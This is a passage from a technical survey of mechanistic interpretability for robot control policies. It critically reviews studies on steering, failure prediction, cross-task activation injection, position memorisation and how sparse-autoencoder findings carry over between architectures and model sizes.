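Researchers can also steer a VLA without training an SAE. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* uses the feed-forward layers, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

The input determines the weights $f_i(x)$, but each vector $w_i$ stays the same. The researchers looked at which words each vector would make more likely if the model were producing text. They grouped vectors associated with words such as "fast", "slow" or "up", then set every weight in a group to a fixed value.

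In simulation, the "fast" groups made OpenVLA's gripper move 28% farther on average than the "slow" groups. On a real arm controlled by π0-FAST, the "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the smallest movements, while the "high" and "fast" groups and random vectors had little effect. In the speed test on the real arm, the researchers computed the steered action at each step but carried out the normal one. The test therefore measured the immediate response to steering, not whether the robot could finish the task at a slower speed in closed loop.

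Jin and colleagues tried the same method with π0.5 on a real arm that had to approach either red or yellow chips. The results from vectors associated with the two colours overlapped with those from random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use linear probes for steering. They set an allowed range for a quantity and edit the activation only if the probe's estimate falls outside it, making the smallest change that brings the estimate back within the range. If the maximum height is 10 cm and the probe estimates 12 cm, the edit lowers the estimate by 2 cm. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of edit to the Sokoban network.

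The edit is guaranteed to change the estimate but not the arm's movement, so Buurmeijer and colleagues tested it on π0.5 in LIBERO and on a physical robot. They report that the robot kept to the limits better and could still do its tasks, with about 1% more computation. Their accounts of OpenVLA differ. The fuller paper reports that linear probes found useful information about states and actions in both types of VLA they studied, with accuracy varying by model, but a conference abstract describes OpenVLA's action-related features as poorly linearly separable.

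Steering seems to change how the arm moves more easily than which object it approaches. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), steering OpenVLA-OFT (a 7-billion-parameter relative of OpenVLA) towards or away from a chosen mug changed the arm's path and speed. But the arm still went to the white mug first, as it would have without steering.

In *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, Khan, Boskov and colleagues combined an SAE with labelled examples. They compared Magma's activations in similar scenes where the gripper should either open or close, and averaged the differences in SAE features. Adding this average made the gripper stay open longer in a task with a carrot and a plate.

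The SAE came from work on the underlying language model and had never been trained on robot data, so the method's success is interesting. But Khan and colleagues tested only one task and reported no comparison with random directions. They also replaced the whole activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction. Jin and colleagues' results for OpenVLA show that reconstruction alone can disrupt a policy, so the experiment needs an unedited reconstruction as a control.

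### Predicting failure

Some researchers use features to predict whether the robot will fail, without changing the network. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied 500 OpenVLA rollouts, about half of which succeeded. They trained classifiers to predict the outcome from SAE features averaged over the last 40 steps.

A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues restored saved simulator states and ran the policy several times from each to find out when recovery stops being possible. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which no tested state had an estimated chance of success above 10%.

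Before that point, the classifier scored 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a low alarm threshold, it caught 88% of failures in time but also raised an alarm in 64% of successful rollouts. With a high threshold, false alarms fell to 14%, but it caught only 33% of failures in time.

Individual features also correlated with the outcome. Of the 30 rollouts in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, typically with the arm almost motionless near its target. The feature may just be active when the arm is stuck. Rogers and colleagues did not report changing it, so there is no evidence that it causes failures. They compared their classifier with a baseline that predicts the most common outcome at that time step. A baseline that took the task into account would be a harder test, since OpenVLA's success rate was 80% on one task and 12% on another.

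### How SAEs compare with simpler methods

Several of these studies measured the same outcome with SAE features and with a simpler method.

| Study and outcome | Policy | SAE features | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues: steps in the intended direction, twelve best tests | OpenVLA | 0.92–1.00 | 0.95–1.00, direction fitted to labels |
| Jin and colleagues: success after edits of equal size | π0.5 action expert | 77.0% | 79.5%, principal component; 89.0%, random direction |
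| Jin and colleagues: success after edits of equal size | OpenVLA | 72.5% | 70.5–73.0%, five other types of direction |
| Ahmed and colleagues: failure detection score | π0.5 | 0.991 | 0.988, full activations |
| Rogers and colleagues: failure prediction score | OpenVLA | 0.81 | 0.80, full activations |
| Jin and colleagues: accuracy in telling successful from failed rollouts | OpenVLA | 0.79–0.93 | 0.89–0.98, full activations |

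A direction fitted to labels steered about as well as an SAE feature in the twelve best tests and much better in the other two, which both tested downward movement. SAE features predicted success or failure about as well as the full activations or somewhat worse.

The equal-size edits help check Jin and colleagues' earlier results. π0.5 succeeded 99.0% of the time without any edit, so even editing a random direction did considerable harm. Editing the SAE feature did more harm, but its 95% interval (74% to 80%) overlapped with the interval for the principal component, a direction along which the activations vary a lot. In OpenVLA, no edit, including the SAE edit, had a clear effect. That test reduced the feature by only 40%, whereas the earlier test removed it completely.

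SAEs did better when Ahmed and colleagues looked for single units that matched a concept. In π0.5, SAE features matched 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for the activation's raw coordinates. This makes an SAE's output easier to read than the raw coordinates. The information is also easy to find without an SAE, since linear probes read all 70 decision concepts that concern a single step of a chunk almost perfectly.

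The main reason to train an SAE is that it might find something nobody thought to label. MIND cannot demonstrate this advantage, because its names come from a fixed list and researchers could train a probe for every item on it. Swann and colleagues' hovering feature is a better example. They found it by looking at when it activated, and steering with it then produced behaviour consistent with their interpretation. Researchers could test how reliable this finding is by repeating the steering over many episodes, counting how often the arm hovers, and comparing the results with steering along random directions of equal size.

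## Whether findings carry over between architectures

Suppose researchers train an SAE on ACT and find that the SAE works well with 64 active features, that the policy seems to memorise where the cube usually lies, and that feature 12 marks a closed gripper. The first result concerns a setting of the method, the second the policy's mechanism, and the third an individual feature. Each could hold in ACT but fail in a VLA, so each needs its own evidence.

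Grant and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, with more than 420,000 rollouts across five VLAs and ACT. They mainly asked whether a policy moves towards the object it sees or replays a movement towards the place where the object lay in training. In normal tests the object is close to its training position, so success rates cannot distinguish the two behaviours.

### Cross-task injection

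To separate them, Grant and colleagues patched activations recorded on a different task into π0.5 throughout whole rollouts.

1. Run the policy on task A and store the activations of the chosen layers at every step of a successful rollout.
2. Put the policy in scene B with the instruction for task B.
3. At each step, overwrite the chosen layers with the activations from the same step of task A. For π0.5, these are layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, at all 50 positions that stand for future actions.
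4. Carry out the resulting actions, take a new image and repeat. If the recording ends first, the policy continues without injection.
5. Compare the actions with those from normal rollouts of A and B.

The comparison uses the cosine similarity between action vectors:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t^{\text{injected}}, a_t^{A}) - \cos(a_t^{\text{injected}}, a_t^{B})$$

$\Delta_t$ is positive when the action is more like the one in task A. The override rate is

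$$\text{OR} = \Pr[\Delta_t > 0.05 \;\mid\; |\Delta_t| > 0.05]$$

The override rate excludes steps in the "tie band", where the two similarities differ by 0.05 or less. If 60 of 100 steps are ties, 38 resemble A and 2 resemble B, the override rate is 38/40, or 95%, although only 38% of all steps clearly resemble A. Grant and colleagues therefore also report a rate that includes ties, the share of all steps with $\Delta_t > 0$.

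| Policy | Episodes | Success at task B | Override, ties excluded | Override, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5%, or 52.8% by gripper velocity |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% by gripper velocity |
| ACT | 10 | 70.0% | 0.0% | not reported |

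Injection stopped all five VLAs from doing task B, but whether they did task A instead depends heavily on the measure. For X-VLA, 60% of steps were ties, so the 99.8% figure covers only the other 40%. For GR00T, one measure compares action vectors, which include rotation and gripper opening, while the second compares only the gripper's velocity. By the second measure, 6.7% of cases resembled task A. A policy that followed neither task would score about 50%, so GR00T's gripper usually moved more as it would in task B than in task A, even though GR00T never completed task B.

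SmolVLA's 52.1% is not comparable with π0.5's 99.6% either. It comes from a different classifier, which labels whole episodes, and it averages the results of two kinds of injection. SmolVLA followed task A in 78.6% of episodes after injection into the action expert and in 25.6% after injection into the vision-language part. The π0.5 figure covers only injection into the expert.

The injection also had a weaker effect in SmolVLA. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Grant and colleagues overwrote this whole total in the other VLAs. SmolVLA's code bypasses the place where they attached the injection, so in SmolVLA they overwrote only what each layer's feed-forward part adds and left the rest unchanged. They attribute the weaker effect to how SmolVLA's two parts exchange information, but a partial injection could produce the same result.

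### Replayed activations or replayed actions

The π0.5 result looks decisive, and a control supports part of it by showing that the content of the recorded activations matters. When Grant and colleagues injected random directions of the same length instead, 45.5% of 200 episodes leaned towards task A, which is about chance.

But layer 17 is the last of the expert's 18 layers, counting from 0. Once the injection has replaced its output at every action position, the network only converts that output into movements, so the camera image can no longer affect the result. π0.5 also starts each chunk from random noise, and Grant and colleagues found that copying the noise along with the activations reproduces the recorded action exactly. Any policy would do the same, even one that normally tracks objects perfectly. The 99.6% is therefore close to what the test's design guarantees and does not show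 that π0.5 normally ignores where objects are.

The test on a physical UR10e, an industrial robot arm, has the same limitation. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks and swapped activations between stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. The arm did the task whose activations were injected in 26 of 26 trials one way and 18 of 26 the other. It never did so without injection, and did so once in 48 trials with random activation directions. They then moved the object 10–15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper on empty air or the wrong block, and released there.

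Without injection, the same policy reached the moved object. Grant and colleagues conclude that the fixed coordinates come from the injected program. That fits a simpler description, in which the injection replays recorded movements and the policy without injection adjusts to the scene.

A high override rate does not mean that the robot performed task A. When the researchers put the recorded steps in random order, 87.0% of 54 episodes still counted as overridden, although a shuffled recording cannot carry out a task from start to finish. A second test, which mixed recorded and live activations, is more informative because the live scene still had some influence. The robot followed task A in 4 of 35 episodes when the recording made up a quarter of the mix, and in 34 when it made up half. However, the mixing took place at both layers, so in the half mix the recording probably supplied more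 than half of the final signal.

A better test would inject activations at the action positions of an early layer only, so that later layers could still use the real image. The OpenVLA-OFT experiments include injection into early layers, but the published rates combine those results with results from injecting into the last layer and into all layers at once.

### Moving the objects

Behavioural benchmarks give better evidence that VLAs memorise positions, because they move the object without altering the network. LIBERO's test tasks are nearly identical to its training tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects, positions, instructions and surroundings. When positions shifted, OpenVLA and π0 failed every time, and π0.5 succeeded in at most 38% of attempts on any group of tasks. The arms often reached for where the object had been in training. When the researchers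 removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models and found the same bias in a milder form.

| Model | Original scenes | Changed object layout | Changed starting pose of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 31.6% | 4.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 77.1% | 37.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 70.4% | 6.6% |
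| UniVLA | 95.2% | 34.3% | 50.3% |

The layout column combines added distractors with moved targets. For π0, UniVLA and several others, moving the target caused most of the drop in performance, and the distractors caused little. The last column is also consistent with memorised movements, since repeating the same movements from a new starting pose ends in the wrong place.

VLAs do not always memorise, though. On the same benchmark, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success over all seven kinds of change, 2.1 points above π0.5, after fine-tuning on the official demonstrations. The model still has trouble with large rearrangements of objects. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% success over 10,030 variants for a model with no extra training on them. These averages include changes of lighting and wording, so they may hide larger losses from moved objects.

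Reliance on position is the best-supported finding that carries over between VLAs, but these benchmarks do not show where in the network it arises. Grant and colleagues attribute it to the action pathway and reject another group's view that the visual encoder drifts during fine-tuning, because probes recover the relevant information with over 99% accuracy. But those probes classify the prompt, and a network can represent its prompt perfectly and still get an object's position wrong.

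### The ACT control

According to the paper's appendix, ACT's actions with and without injection were identical down to the last bit over ten pairs of runs between the cube-transfer and insertion tasks. Its override rate of 0% therefore can't be taken as evidence that small policies resist injection. The 70% in the table is how often ACT normally succeeds at insertion from those ten starting positions.

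The replaced activations never reached the output, because the actions would have changed at least slightly if anything downstream had used them. ACT's lack of a language pathway, which Grant and colleagues point out, cannot explain this, because the injection into π0.5's action expert did not go through language either. More likely, they attached the injection to a part of ACT that it does not use when it runs, such as the extra encoder for the style variable, which ACT drops after training.

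Their general check would not have caught this. They confirmed that an injection designed to change nothing left the actions unchanged, but a disconnected injection would also leave them unchanged. Adding a large random vector and confirming that the arm moves differently would show that the injection is connected.

Even if the injection had worked, the result would have been hard to interpret, because ACT normally learns one task at a time and the two tasks would come from separately trained networks. There is no reason to expect coordinate 100 to represent the same thing in both. A closer match to the VLA tests would be to train a single ACT policy with the cube in many places, then copy early activations from a run with the cube on the left into a run with it on the right.

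ACT accounts for 1,870 of the 420,000 rollouts, and the researchers trained no SAEs on it. Its other results come from covering part of the camera image or adding noise to it, which made every cube transfer fail. These results show that the policy relies on its camera image. The study doesn't test whether a result on an 80-million-parameter policy predicts a result on a 3-billion-parameter one.

### Instructions

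The five VLAs also differ in how much they depend on language. A linear probe on each model's late layers identified the prompt's category with over 99% accuracy, as expected, since the prompt is part of the input. The researchers then replaced the instruction with an empty string.

| Policy | Object tasks: with → without instruction | Goal tasks: with → without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% |
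| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0.0% | not reported |

All ten goal tasks share one scene, so a policy cannot identify the task from the image alone. In the object tasks, the scene gives more of a clue. Every policy with results for both sets needed the instruction more in the goal tasks, so this ordering carries over between architectures, but the size of the effect does not. On the same object tasks, removing the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 4 points and SmolVLA's to zero.

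An empty prompt is also an unusual input, so a policy's failure on one does not prove that it normally uses the instruction's meaning. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. Independent work by Fei and colleagues supports the OpenVLA-OFT result, as they also found that the policy's success on object tasks hardly changed without an instruction.

Grant and colleagues located where the instruction acts with a more careful experiment. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then edited the activations in the vision-language part to supply the missing goal.

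| Policy | Filler only | With the best additive edit | With a random edit | Form of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12 of 150 | 113 of 150 | 6 of 150 | One direction for all instruction positions |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 10 of 100 | A separate vector for each position |
| X-VLA | 2 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 3 of 90 | Separate vectors, image positions included |
| SmolVLA | 0 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 0 of 150 | A separate vector for each position |
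| OpenVLA-OFT | 6 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 | None worked |

Unlike the injection into the last layer, these edits leave the policy to find the object and plan the movement itself, so they are good evidence that the vision-language part can select the goal in four of the five architectures. The form of the signal carries over less well. A single direction was enough in π0.5, but in SmolVLA it failed in all 150 attempts. The layers that worked also had to be found by trial. In π0.5, layers 2 and 5 worked after layers 9 and 13 had failed. The edits came from rollouts in the same scene with the true instruction, so they restored a goal the policy could already carry out, and no other instruction conflicted with it.

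### Settings for sparse autoencoders

An SAE for π0.5 can process each of the 50 action positions separately, or it can process their average and write one reconstruction back to all 50, which Grant and colleagues call mean pooling. They trained both kinds on every VLA and ran the robot with the reconstructions in place.

| Policy | No SAE | SAE on each position | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
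| π0.5, action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, action part | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

The pooled SAEs for π0.5 explained more than 95% of the variance, yet the robot almost always failed. Both can be true because the SAEs were trained on averages across positions. For example, if two positions hold the values 1 and 3, an SAE can reproduce their average of 2 perfectly, but writing 2 into both positions erases the difference between the earlier and later actions. For π0.5, that difference separates approaching an object from grasping it.

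*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites this study for the finding that averaging destroys information critical for action. The table supports that finding for two of the five VLAs. Grant and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the architecture, but their comparison has two weaknesses.

Poor SAE reconstruction may again have had little effect on SmolVLA because the intervention was partial. The SAEs replaced only what the feed-forward part of a layer adds. With that contribution set to zero in one expert layer at a time, success on goal tasks was still 71.0%, compared with 74.8% normally. If the policy can work without the contribution, it can also work with a poor reconstruction of it.

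The method of writing the result back also matters. The two options are

$$\text{replacement:}\; h \leftarrow \hat h \qquad\qquad \text{residual:}\; h \leftarrow h + (\hat h_{\text{edited}} - \hat h)$$

Replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction discards everything the SAE failed to capture, so Jin and colleagues used residual write-back. In single matched tests with pooled SAEs, switching from replacement to residual write-back raised the success rate from 0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% on GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% on X-VLA. They did not run this test on π0.5. Without an edit, residual write-back returns the original activation exactly, so these recoveries show that it does less harm than replacement, but they are not evidence that the pooled SAE captured the information that replacement discards.

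The matched test results also conflict with the table. X-VLA succeeded 80.4% of the time in the table but 3.3% in the matched test, although the paper states that all its pooled results use replacement. The tested layer may have been unusual, or the main X-VLA and GR00T results may have used residual write-back, as the paper's introduction implies. If they used write-back, part of the apparent difference between architectures would be a difference in procedure.

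SAE settings do not carry over reliably even within one model. In π0.5's vision-language part, success was 60–85% with pooled SAEs in the last four layers and 0% with them in layers 0 to 12. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 in one π0.5 layer increased success on goal tasks from 50.0% to 93.3%. In X-VLA, pooling did little harm to movement but removed the instruction signal. The goal edit worked in 54 of 90 episodes through an SAE on each position, but in only 2 of 90 through a pooled one.

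One negative result held in all five VLAs. Adding a training term that makes the SAE's codes similar at neighbouring time steps lowered success compared with ordinary per-position SAEs. The term made neighbouring codes almost identical, which removed information about the phase of the movement. The researchers tried only one strength of the term, and a weaker version might do less damage.

### From mazes to a 3D navigation model

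*Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026) takes a measurement used on small puzzle-solving networks and applies it to a larger model of indoor scenes. The small networks, HRM and TRM, solve mazes by repeatedly updating two hidden states, which their designers call high-level and low-level. These names alone are not evidence that the high-level state handles the whole route and the low-level state handles single moves.

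To test this, the researchers added noise to the activation for one cell of the maze and recorded how much the activations for all other cells changed. Their locality score is the share of the total change that falls on cells within one step along the path. Noise in the high-level state gave scores of 0.373 in HRM and 0.580 in TRM, against 0.026 expected by chance. The supposedly global state therefore writes information locally within a cycle, although repeated updates can spread it further.

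They then applied the idea to MTU3D, which finds objects in 3D scenes for a navigating agent, and defined an object's neighbourhood as the set of objects closest to it in the room. When they corrupted one object's features at the input to the model's grounding module, the effects were more local than chance, with a score of 0.479 against a chance level of 0.359. Inside the encoder that follows, the effects were no more local than chance in any of the four layers. The encoder's attention still favoured nearby objects, so an attention map alone would have suggested that the effects stayed local.

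The measurement carried over to the larger model, but the finding from the mazes held at only one boundary there. Even this comparison is loose, because inside the encoder the researchers restored clean activations instead of adding noise, and a set of about seven nearby objects is a much broader neighbourhood than the next cell of a maze. MTU3D also differs from the puzzle networks in its task, inputs and training, so its size is only one possible reason for the different result.

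### Individual features and shared dictionaries

Two SAEs trained separately have no common numbering, so feature 12 in ACT and feature 12 in π0.5 are unrelated. Matching features by name is not enough to show that they correspond. Grant and colleagues found features for 79 concepts, with heavy overlap between models, but they defined the concepts by which tasks involve them and searched every model for the same ones, such as "open" and "bowl", so the names were likely to overlap.

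The effects of the features differed much more than their names, so results from one model would be a poor guide to the others. Ablating a single feature left success unchanged in 28% of combinations of concept and task in SmolVLA, 54% in π0.5, 59% in GR00T, 82% in X-VLA and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT. Grant and colleagues infer that the networks spread concepts over several features, but some features may also be unused or misnamed. In most layers of π0.5's expert and GR00T's action part, however, at least 40% of ablations cut success by 50 points or more.

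An SAE's dictionary may fail in a new setting even when the architecture stays the same. In the first layer of X-VLA, the SAE for LIBERO explained 99% of the variance in LIBERO activations, but only 34% in activations from a different simulated robot, the WidowX. By the middle layers, it explained none of the variance in the WidowX activations.

In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) compared seven policies, four of which also learn to predict how the scene will change. They trained separate SAEs for each policy and applied the same measurements to all the policies' features, instead of matching features one by one. These included the four measurements that Swann and colleagues used to separate general from memorised features. They also added measurements of whether a feature relates to future states and actions. The policies that generate future images before acting had the clearest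 predictive features. The method's weak point is the shared classifier that sorts the features, since Swann and colleagues' two classifiers could disagree about the same feature.

A shared dictionary would allow a more direct comparison. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use one sparse code $Z$:

$$Z = \text{encoder}_i(A^{(i)}), \qquad \hat A^{(j)} = Z\,D^{(j)}$$

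Here $A^{(i)}$ holds the activations of model $i$, and $D^{(j)}$ holds the directions for model $j$. Suppose ACT and π0.5 process the same recorded frames. Training would encode ACT's activations on a frame and try to reconstruct π0.5's activations from that code. Each entry of the code has a direction in both networks, so if entry 12 is active whenever the gripper is closed, researchers could ablate its direction in each network and compare what the arms do.

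*SPARC* (2025) forces the same dictionary entries to be active in every model and trains each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations. This makes features easier to compare but builds in some of the agreement. A concept that only π0.5 represents does not fit naturally in a code that ACT must share. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) criticises such methods for aligning concepts only by their index, while each model keeps its own version of the concept. Grant and colleagues leave shared dictionaries for robot policies to future work.

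Evidence from language models suggests that a single direction can be transferred between networks. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps between the activations of 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They then took a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers in one model, mapped it to a target model, and used it to choose answers there. The table shows the improvement from the mapped direction as a share of the improvement from the target model's own direction.

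| Data used to fit the map | ARC science questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus unlabelled questions with candidate answers | 88% | 98% |
| Grade-school mathematics only | −66% | 15% |

A probe for positive and negative reviews behaved similarly. Its accuracy was 81.7% with the general map and 89.6% after the researchers added unlabelled reviews to the data for fitting the map, about the same as the target's own probe. The map has to be fitted on the kind of activation that the direction is applied to. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but these did not help much without candidate answers. By analogy, if a map between two robot policies were fitted on frames of free movement, it might fail to carry over a direction for contact. The study did not test SAE features or circuits.

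### Predicting a large model from a small one

Advocates of small models often expect findings to carry over to much larger ones. *Position* (2025), which argues that leading AI companies should release small versions of their models, predicts that an intervention found in a 1-billion-parameter model will steer the same concepts in a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper bases this prediction on other research about scaling and does not test it.

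Whether a finding carries over depends heavily on the level at which it is described. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tracked attention heads that attend to the previous word in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads developed similarly in every model and appeared earlier in training in the larger ones, but their positions in the network were less consistent. A researcher who had studied only the smallest model could reasonably have predicted that the largest would have such heads, but might have looked for them in the wrong layer.

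Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) come closest to predicting one model's important components from another's, in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. They scored how important each attention head and feed-forward block is for a task in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A learned matrix converted these 528 scores into 700 scores for the 3-billion-parameter version. In the strictest test, they trained the matrix on five tasks and predicted the larger model's important components for a sixth.

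Each prediction was judged by keeping the top-scoring components intact, corrupting the rest and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. Averaged over the six tasks, the predicted scores reached 0.44, compared with 0.38 for scores measured directly in the larger model and 0.25 for a random matrix. Scrambling the small model's scores still gave an average of about 0.30, so a little of the success came from the matrix alone. The predictions were weaker when the models differed more in size, and much weaker for Qwen models.

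This is a prediction for a new task, not for an unseen model, because training the matrix required experiments on the larger model. Armstrong and colleagues also needed the target's activations to fit their maps. In robotics, no study appears to have used a small policy to predict an interpretability result in a large one before running the experiment. Grant and colleagues do predict that policies which respond more to each new observation will be harder to override, but they base this on other VLAs and have not tested it.

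Testing whether findings carry over would need few new tools. Researchers could train an ACT policy and fine-tune a VLA on the same demonstrations, then use the ACT results to write down a prediction for the VLA, such as how far success will fall when an SAE averages over action positions. The prediction would have to be more accurate than a simple guess based on other VLAs. In this example that guess would be poor, because the five VLAs measured so far range from 3% to 83% success.
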